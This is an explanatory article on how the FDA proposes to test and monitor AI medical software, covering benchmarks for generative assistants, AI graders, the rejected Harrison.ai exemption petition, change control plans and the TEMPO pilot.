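|---|---|---|
| Tells a doctor that the X-ray probably shows a small collapsed lung | Informs | Severe, though the doctor can look at the X-ray |
| Tells the doctor to insert a chest drain | Directs action | Severe |
| Tells a patient at home that her chest pain can wait until Monday | Directs action | Severe, and she cannot check the advice |
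| Orders a repeat X-ray after the doctor agrees | Acts under supervision | Usually limited |
| Orders a repeat X-ray without asking | Acts alone | Usually limited |

A single conversation can move between the first two rows, so the FDA wants to consider how conversations realistically develop and treats directing somebody as a matter of degree. An answer can be directive without the word "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make it less directive. The FDA would also count harm from both missed illnesses and unnecessary referrals. A program that sends everybody with chest pain to hospital will miss no collapsed lungs, but it will fill the emergency department with people who did not need to come.

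The chart is easier to understand than to apply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complains in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that companies and reviewers lack a consistent basis for placing a product on it, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. Covington adds that the FDA has not said how the chart relates to the three existing device classes or how much evidence each part requires. Two companies could therefore describe the same assistant differently and plan very different tests.

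### Ten elements of a benchmark

The FDA would have developers run benchmarks, which are large, reusable sets of test questions and tasks, before any test in clinical conditions. It suggests ten elements in four groups, from which the developer would choose according to the intended use and the risk. The last column shows a possible test for the chat assistant.

| Group | Element | Example for the assistant |
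|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognises danger and escalates in time | The doctor mentions falling blood pressure in her fourth message |
| Safety | Stays within its scope, without refusing proper questions | A user insists on an opinion about a child's X-ray |
| Safety | Admits uncertainty | The X-ray is too blurred to measure the collapse |
| Clinical proficiency | Has correct, current clinical knowledge | The doctor asks when a small collapse needs no treatment |
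| Clinical proficiency | Gathers and analyses information | The lung looks normal but the patient is breathless |
| Clinical proficiency | Handles quantities | The chart gives the patient's weight in pounds |
| Clinical proficiency | Communicates clearly, without encouraging over-reliance | Doctors explain in their own words what the answer told them |
| Generalisability | Gives reliable answers | The tester repeats and rewords the question about flying |
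| Generalisability | Works for different groups | Users write in different dialects or with limited literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Plans and acts safely over several steps | The hospital's ordering system returns an error |

The last row applies only to agentic software, which carries out tasks in several steps or operates other programs. If the ordering system fails, the assistant should report it, since a doctor who thinks the X-ray has been ordered will not order it again.

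Grouping the tests this way can reveal weaknesses that an overall score hides. An assistant could score 95% overall while answering every knowledge question correctly but half the dosing questions wrongly. To catch this, the company would need to give each group its own score and pass mark.

### The finished product and the model inside it

The FDA would test the final product as the company means to deploy it. A good score for the foundation model alone would not be enough, because the company adds its own instructions, reference documents, filters and screens. For example, if the company limits answers to two sentences, the finished assistant may leave out a warning that the foundation model could have given, such as that the patient has to return if she becomes breathless. Filters can also block a legitimate question about morphine because it looks like a request for illegal drugs.

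The FDA still needs to know something about the model inside the product, so it asks whether the model's owner could voluntarily send it a confidential file, which developers of medical products could refer to with the owner's permission. The FDA already accepts such "master files" for devices. The lawyer Brigid Bondoc, quoted in MedTech Dive, compares the model's owner to a drug capsule maker that may not want to tell drug companies its recipe, though the FDA has to know it to judge the drug.

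According to Innolitics and Hall Render, the file could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures, health benchmark results by patient group, safety filters, and a commitment to announce updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device developer would still have to prove that its own product works.

The file would save repeated work if fifty products use the same model. But the model's owner has little reason to submit one, as the FDA acknowledges. Medical devices are a small market for a company that sells a general model to everybody. Device developers could give owners a reason by choosing only models with a file, but a small developer has little power to demand one from a large supplier. In the meantime, the collapsed-lung company could look for a contract that keeps one version available for a fixed period and requires notice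 before any change.

### Who grades the answers

Someone has to judge whether each answer is acceptable. The FDA suggests that developers fix the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, base the rules on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them, and use graders who are independent of both the device developer and the model's owner. It is also considering whether outside organisations could hold secret test sets, run parts of the test or supply expert graders.

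The same independence would apply if the grader is a language model. Innolitics welcomes this, since it sells help with such applications and has long argued for AI graders. It proposes, for example, that people grade 1,000 reports and that a model checked against those grades then handles the other 9,000. The saving would be large. To show that fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, a company needs about 370 answers with no dangerous ones. To show that fewer than 0.1% are, it needs about 3,700, and more if any turn out to be dangerous. Few companies can pay doctors to read that many answers for each new version.

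The usual way to check an AI grader is to count how often it agrees with doctors, but this can be misleading when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the grader catches 90 of them but also flags 198 safe ones. It agrees with the doctors on 97.9% of the answers, while a grader that approved everything would agree on 99% and catch no dangerous answers. The company should therefore report how many dangerous answers the grader catches, and have doctors read all the answers it flags and a random sample of the rest.

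A grader can also share the assistant's errors. If both learned from the same outdated guideline, the grader will approve the outdated advice. Using a grader from another company reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because the companies train their models on much of the same public text. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025), whose lead author worked at the FDA, sorts the methods into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by models, and weighs the advantages of each. A sensible plan would use all three, with people grading the answers that could do the most harm.

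### Why a good exam score can mislead

Public benchmarks are cheap and let anyone compare products, but the FDA names three problems with them. The first is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. This is a form of leakage, and it inflates the score just as having one patient's X-rays in both the training and test data does. Contamination is harder to prevent because language models learn from much of the public internet.

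A benchmark is saturated once most models score close to 100%, and its scores then no longer distinguish good models from better ones. A benchmark may also be unrepresentative, for example because it consists of tidy exam questions, whereas real users leave out relevant facts.

Secret questions would solve the first problem, but they are hard to reconcile with the FDA's description of a benchmark. The law firm WSGR reports that the FDA uses the word for tests that are "well-defined, published, and reusable". Publishing a test lets everybody check that it is fair, but the next model can then learn the answers. An outside body could publish the method and a few sample questions, keep the rest secret, and replace some of them every year.

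A clean, difficult and secret exam can still measure the wrong thing, because exams usually test the model alone. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, examined what happens when ordinary people use a language model. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally choose. Participants were given written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance.

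| | Models working alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants with a language model did no better than those without one. They often gave the model incomplete information and did not always use its correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated users, but the results did not predict how real people would fail.

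All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so the gap may be smaller today. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. But the study shows that a model can nearly always name the condition while the product built on it does not help the people who use it. The study is also a reason for caution about virtual patients, which the FDA mentions as a possible way to automate testing. They can ask an assistant thousands of questions overnight, but they tend to describe their symptoms more clearly than people do.

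### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks may not predict performance in real use, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. The five forms it lists increase in rigour and in patients' exposure to the software. Developers would choose among them according to the risk, and not every product would need a study that follows new patients.

| Form | What the company might do | What it could miss |
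|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Put questions from past cases to the assistant, with the original X-rays | How the doctor would have replied to the assistant's answer |
| Shadow deployment (a silent test) | Run the assistant on live cases and hide its answers | The rest of the conversation |
| Standardised patients | Have trained actors play patients who use the version for the public | The confusion of people who are really ill |
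| Clinician adjudication | Have specialists judge its answers in real cases, with or without knowing the source | Whether the user understood the answer |
| Prospective study | Let doctors or patients use it and record what happens, sometimes in a randomised trial | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Silent tests work less well for chat software than for image readers. A program that drafts reports can run silently because the X-ray arrives whether or not anybody reads the draft. In a conversation, a doctor who sees no answer can't respond to it, so the test ends after one message. The company would learn more about the chat assistant from a small supervised trial in which a second doctor checks every answer before anyone acts on it.

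The company also needs something to compare the answers with. Where there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a "median clinician in practice". The choice can change the result. If radiologists answer 95% of the questions acceptably, typical emergency doctors 80% and the assistant 88%, the assistant does better than the emergency doctors but worse than the radiologists. The FDA also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That comparison is the most useful one for a hospital with no radiologist at night, but it would not justify letting a teaching hospital replace a specialist with something worse.

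### Objections to the FDA's approach

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report by the regulatory professionals' society. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Much of the argument is about the FDA's comparison of AI software with doctors. The agency calls its approach "competency-based" and says it drew on how clinicians train, sit exams and work under supervision. The Chamber of Commerce objects that the word implies a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's information or recognising when the patient needs urgent care, and a clear account of where the software fails.

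The objection is partly right. An exam can test only a small part of medicine, but doctors who pass have also spent years treating patients under supervision, and somebody who can manage a difficult drug interaction can normally convert pounds to kilograms. A language model may manage the interaction but get the conversion wrong, so a sample of its answers is weaker evidence of how it will do on other tasks. The FDA's ten elements partly address this by testing such abilities separately. The agency would also choose which elements to test based on the software's intended use, so its plan is closer to the Chamber's than the dispute suggests. The word "competency" could still matter in advertising, because a hospital may think that passing a "competency assessment" is equivalent to having a licence to practise.

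In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion among regulators. The academics Patel and Blumenthal, whose work the FDA cites, proposed that AI tools train with expert clinicians and then be certified. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* notes that the certifying body could be the FDA or a new national board run jointly by public and private organisations.

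The FDA has replied that it would adapt the comparison to device law and continue to regulate devices, whatever technology they use. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) says that the ideas about testing before sale appear to fit existing procedures, but that those about monitoring afterwards may need new powers. That seems right for a product with a narrow purpose, because the FDA can already ask the maker of an insulin app or an X-ray assistant for evidence that it does what the maker claims. It is harder to say whether the FDA's existing powers are enough for a general medical assistant, which would cover most of what a family doctor does.

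More troubling for a developer, Lenz also argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for checks that device makers already carry out, and that the FDA has not explained how to write the requirements that determine the pass marks. Anybody could test the collapsed-lung program's requirement that a score of 50 produce a flag, but "the assistant answers safely" cannot be tested that way.

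A company could start with the questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous. One requirement might read: "If the X-ray shows a collapsed lung and the user asks about flying, the answer must advise against it until the lung has fully expanded." Doctors could write a few hundred such rules, and graders could check thousands of conversations against them with few disagreements. The rules would not cover every question a user might ask, and the FDA asks whether it could accept more of that uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. But without defining which answers to the dangerous questions are unacceptable, the company would have no basis for choosing a pass mark.

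## How much testing can wait until after sale?

The FDA raised the idea of accepting more uncertainty about generative AI before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The same trade is possible for any medical AI software. The main argument for it is that a pre-market test measures one version of a product on patients from a few chosen hospitals, and ordinary use soon produces far more data.

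Suppose 100 emergency departments buy the collapsed-lung program and each takes 50 chest X-rays a day. If 2% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, the program analyses 100 collapses a day, so in two days it processes as many as the 200 in its pre-market test. That test included only about ten patients over 85. If one in twenty collapses is in this age group, the hospitals will see 108 such cases in about three weeks, enough to test the program's sensitivity in these patients properly.

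Software can also become less accurate after the test even if nobody changes it, a problem called performance drift. The National Center for Health Research's *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation* (2026) lists common causes, such as new imaging machines, different settings, and changes in the patients or in how staff work. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machines with ones that sharpen edges more strongly, the program may start to mistake skin folds for collapsed lungs. The company could not have tested for this if the new machines did not exist at the time. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) adds that freezing an AI model after clearance can increase the risk to patients, because the developer cannot easily make the updates that would keep it accurate.

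### Why monitoring is a weak substitute

Using a program in many departments produces data quickly, but it also spreads errors quickly. If the company had tested its program badly and the true sensitivity was 70% instead of 90%, the program would miss 20 more collapsed lungs a day across the 100 departments. Over three months, it would fail to move 1,800 more patients to the front of the queue, none of whom had agreed to take part in a test.

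A single hospital would also be slow to notice a problem. Suppose one department compares the program's flags with its radiologists' reports and raises an alarm if the program misses 15 or more of 90 collapsed lungs, about three months' worth. If the sensitivity is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is 3%. If it has dropped to 80%, the department has almost a one in five chance of not noticing. Pooling the data from all 100 departments would reveal a general decline within days, but it would hide a fault at one hospital, because a drop from 90% to 80% in one department lowers the overall figure to only 89.9%.

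These calculations also assume that the radiologists' reports are right, so a collapse that both the radiologist and the program miss will not count as an error. For other diseases, it takes longer to find out whether the program was right. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA points out that a doctor often cannot tell a true mark on a mammogram from a false one without a biopsy.

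Problem reports are no better as a warning system. Radiologists who disagree with a program normally write their own conclusion in the patient's report and move on, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). They rarely stop to file a report in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems. Hospitals also receive no dedicated payment for checking AI products, and small practices have to rely largely on the seller's assurances.

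Finally, a product is much harder to remove from the market than to keep off it. Before sale, the developer has to show that the product works, but afterwards a product that may not work stays on the market until somebody demonstrates a problem. By then hospitals have paid for it and reorganised their work around it. American radiologists went on using the older mammography software for years after a large study had found more false alarms and no clear gain in cancers detected.

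### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA on 22 October 2025 to move much of its oversight to after sale (Becker's Hospital Review). By law, such a petition counts as granted if the FDA does not answer within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025), so the agency had until about 20 April 2026.

The petition covered four types of device:

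- software that helps diagnose lesions suspected of being cancer;
- medical image analysers, which mark suspicious areas;
- software that both detects and diagnoses disease;
- triage and notification software, such as the collapsed-lung program.

A company that already had one 510(k) clearance could have released further products of these types without another. For triage software, the earlier clearance had to be for triage software too. For the other three types, a clearance for any one of them would have been enough. The company would also have needed a plan to monitor the product after sale. According to the American College of Radiology, the software would have had to let hospitals export its results and show its instructions on screen. The company could have sold it only to sites that trained their staff, and the main users had to be able to interpret the images without the software.

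The existing special controls would have stayed in force, so companies would still have had to prove their claims before sale, but nobody outside the company would have checked the proof. The company with clearance for software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays could have used that clearance to release a program that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It would have written its own monitoring plan and decided when a result was bad enough to act on, although the FDA would have kept its usual powers over recalls and inspections.

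The radiology societies disagreed about the petition. RSNA opposed it, arguing that AI errors can go unnoticed, that success with one product is weak evidence about the next, and that monitoring after sale is too undeveloped to replace review. The American College of Radiology neither supported nor opposed it, but made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it. For example, companies should have to join an independent national registry that compares results between hospitals, and publish a summary of each product to replace the lost 510(k) summary. The College also warned that a company might seek an easy clearance to unlock the exemption for something more complex. It proposed that a clearance for software that reads chest X-rays should not count towards an exemption for software that reads chest CT scans.

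The FDA refused the petition in full on 1 April 2026. It did so even though the Trump administration had told the agency to remove barriers for health AI companies, and the new head of its digital health centre had worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary, according to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026). *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency considered the exemption legally impossible and against the public interest. The FDA said that letting a manufacturer's own plan replace review was "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health".

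Harrison.ai argued that there were few reports of harm from such software. The FDA answered that nobody records a false positive as an adverse event, and that its own reviews may be one reason there are so few reports.

The FDA's best evidence came from its own files. Carey reports that the agency reviewed every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code for this kind of software over several years. Before clearing them, it had put every one on hold, which stops a review until the company answers the FDA's questions, and the reasons always included defects in the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software, which undermines the petition's assumption that one clearance teaches a company to test its next product properly.

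Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, which attributes most of the holds, rather than all of them, to testing defects. If every applicant fails at first, it argues, the FDA's expectations may be the problem. The figure alone cannot settle this, because some holds may have exposed a program that missed too many cancers and others may have been requests for a better table. The FDA could help by publishing what changed during each hold, such as whether the company collected more cases or dropped a claim. Harrison.ai wants the agency to track how often companies remove findings from a product in response to the agency's questions.

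The company's argument about the amount of testing is stronger. It says that AI in other countries can check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, while its own nine FDA clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. At the roughly 108 diseased cases per finding calculated earlier, testing 100 findings could take about 10,800 cases. The number would be lower because one X-ray often shows several findings, but some findings are rare in any archive. However, the petition kept the existing special controls, so a company that obeyed them would have saved review time but avoided few of the tests.

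Harrison.ai now supports changing the tests themselves, with standalone studies replacing reader studies as the main evidence, because clinicians check what the software tells them. The American College of Radiology suggested something similar for products that only qualified readers may use. But the qualified radiologists in the mammography studies did no better with the software. Harrison.ai's request that the FDA accept more data from other countries is easier to grant, provided the patients and machines resemble American ones.

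### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA suggested that companies use a predetermined change control plan instead. In such a plan, a developer lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the list together with the product. The developer can then make those changes without a new application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance on AI devices, a plan should have three parts. Suppose the collapsed-lung company expects hospitals to buy a new make of portable X-ray machine:

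| Part of the plan | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Description of the change | Retrain the model on X-rays from the new machine, and add that machine to the list of compatible ones |
| Protocol | Test the new version on 200 new collapsed lungs from the new machine and 200 from the old ones, all from hospitals that supplied no training data. Release it only if the lower end of the sensitivity interval is above 80% on the new machine, and sensitivity on the old ones is no more than 5 percentage points worse than before |
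| Impact assessment | Retraining may make the program worse on the old machines, which is why the protocol tests both |

A year after clearance, the company follows the protocol. The new version flags 178 of the 200 collapsed lungs from the new machine, or 89%, with an interval from about 84% to 93%, so it passes that part. On the old machines, the current version flags 180 and the new one flags 168, which is 6 points worse, so the company cannot release the update. It can retrain the model and test it again, but only on new cases, and a good plan would include that rule. When a version passes, the company releases it, updates the labelling and tells hospitals what has changed.

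The plan covers only the changes it lists. *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, an explanation by the engineering firm StarFish Medical, notes that other changes still go to the FDA for review if they would normally need it. The company could not use its plan to start analysing children's X-rays or to claim that the program rules out a collapsed lung.

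As under the Harrison.ai petition, the company judges its own test results, but here the FDA has already agreed to the test and the pass mark for that particular product. The company proves its original claim before sale and each update before release, so only the results of the agreed tests on updates come after sale. This is the most defensible of the arrangements described here.

Such a plan is less useful against drift, because it allows the company to update the program but does not normally require it to, and a failed test blocks the new version without removing the old one. RSNA therefore wants the FDA to make these plans compulsory and strengthen them. Under its proposal, radiologists as well as companies could report falls in performance directly to the agency, and hospitals would have long-term access to earlier versions so that they could check whether an update caused a problem.

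### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA has gone much further for some products that help manage chronic disease. Its *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) describes a pilot, announced that December, that lets companies offer a device before authorisation, but only for care under a new Medicare scheme that pays for measurable improvements in patients' health. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic risk; established disease of the same kinds; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression or anxiety.

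Before joining the pilot, a company has to supply data showing that the device is adequately safe, works as designed and could reasonably be expected to help patients, but it can wait to prove that patients do benefit. During the pilot, it has to collect data and report to the FDA at intervals such as every six months, and it eventually has to apply for authorisation. The FDA can also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics committees, which normally protect people who use an unproven device.

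In July 2026, the FDA chose the first participant in its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices, a glucose monitoring programme from Dexcom. The FDA's notice, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), says the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for the uses being studied. MedTech Dive names another participant, Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides talking therapy by phone.

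TEMPO limits the harm by excluding devices that could pose a serious risk. The collapsed-lung program would not qualify, since it is used in emergency care for a condition that can kill. TEMPO is weaker on the quality of evidence, because the FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan but does not list a comparison group. People often join a diabetes programme when their blood sugar is unusually high, and it tends to fall somewhat afterwards whatever they do. If the average drops in six months, the company may be able to meet its goal with a device that does nothing.

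The conditions for stopping are also vague. Medicare may remove organisations that fail its standards for quality, safety or outcomes, and it will publish their results. The FDA can resume enforcing its rules, but it has not published what results would lead it to do so. Each company proposes its own timetable for applying for authorisation.

### Staged approval and hospital-built models

Japan divides the evidence more formally. Under its staged approval scheme for software, a developer first shows that the product is safe and probably effective, often with laboratory tests or a small early trial. The health ministry then approves it with a limited claim. The developer collects evidence in ordinary use and applies again to claim the full clinical benefit. For the collapsed-lung program, the developer might first claim that it detects air around the lung with a stated accuracy, and later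 that patients get treatment sooner.

Letting a developer sell software on a narrow claim and widen it after further testing fits the principle that a developer should claim only what it has proved. If the later evidence is disappointing, the developer does not get the wider claim, but the product may stay on the market and doctors may go on using it for the unconfirmed benefit. The staged authorisation proposed in Britain would have the same problem unless the first permission expired automatically.

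Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has proposed a separate arrangement for models built in academic hospitals, which have the records to build a model, specialists to check it and the ability to see directly what happens to the patients. Regulators could let these hospitals start with local evidence, and could reasonably ask each one to prove before use that its model is accurate on its own patients. Proof that the model works elsewhere could wait until another hospital wanted it, but would still be needed, given how widely the results of Epic's first sepsis model varied between hospitals. Because the hospital would be judging its own product, somebody outside it would also need to see the results and have the power to stop the model's use.

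### Accepting more uncertainty for generative AI

The FDA raised the possibility of leaving some testing until after sale in its August 2026 discussion paper, but it has not said which claims could wait or what would trigger withdrawal. The idea makes most sense for rare errors. To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, the company with the chat assistant would need experts to check about 37,000 answers without finding a dangerous one. A product in wide use could produce that many in a day, but experts would still have to read them, and a patient may act on a dangerous answer before they find it.

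It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on updates from the companies. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same publication that sellers should keep their products working well but do not always do so. The FDA refused to rely on manufacturers' own plans when Harrison.ai proposed this for X-ray software, whose errors are much easier to count.

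### What can reasonably wait

Evidence can wait most safely when errors do little lasting harm and are discovered quickly. The company should prove the collapsed-lung program's overall accuracy before sale, because testing on stored X-rays is cheap and a bad program could affect thousands of patients within months. Precise accuracy figures for small subgroups could wait, with a warning in the meantime, as could measurements of waiting times at a wide range of hospitals. If the company claims that the program rules out a collapsed lung, almost all the evidence of its accuracy should come before sale, because a patient sent home by mistake may die before monitoring detects the error.

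The regulator should also set the stopping rule before sale. It could let the authorisation lapse after 18 months unless the company submits results from at least ten hospitals, checked by an outside body. It could also suspend the authorisation earlier if the whole confidence interval for sensitivity falls below 80%. A company that collected no data would then have to stop selling, whereas under most present arrangements it can continue.
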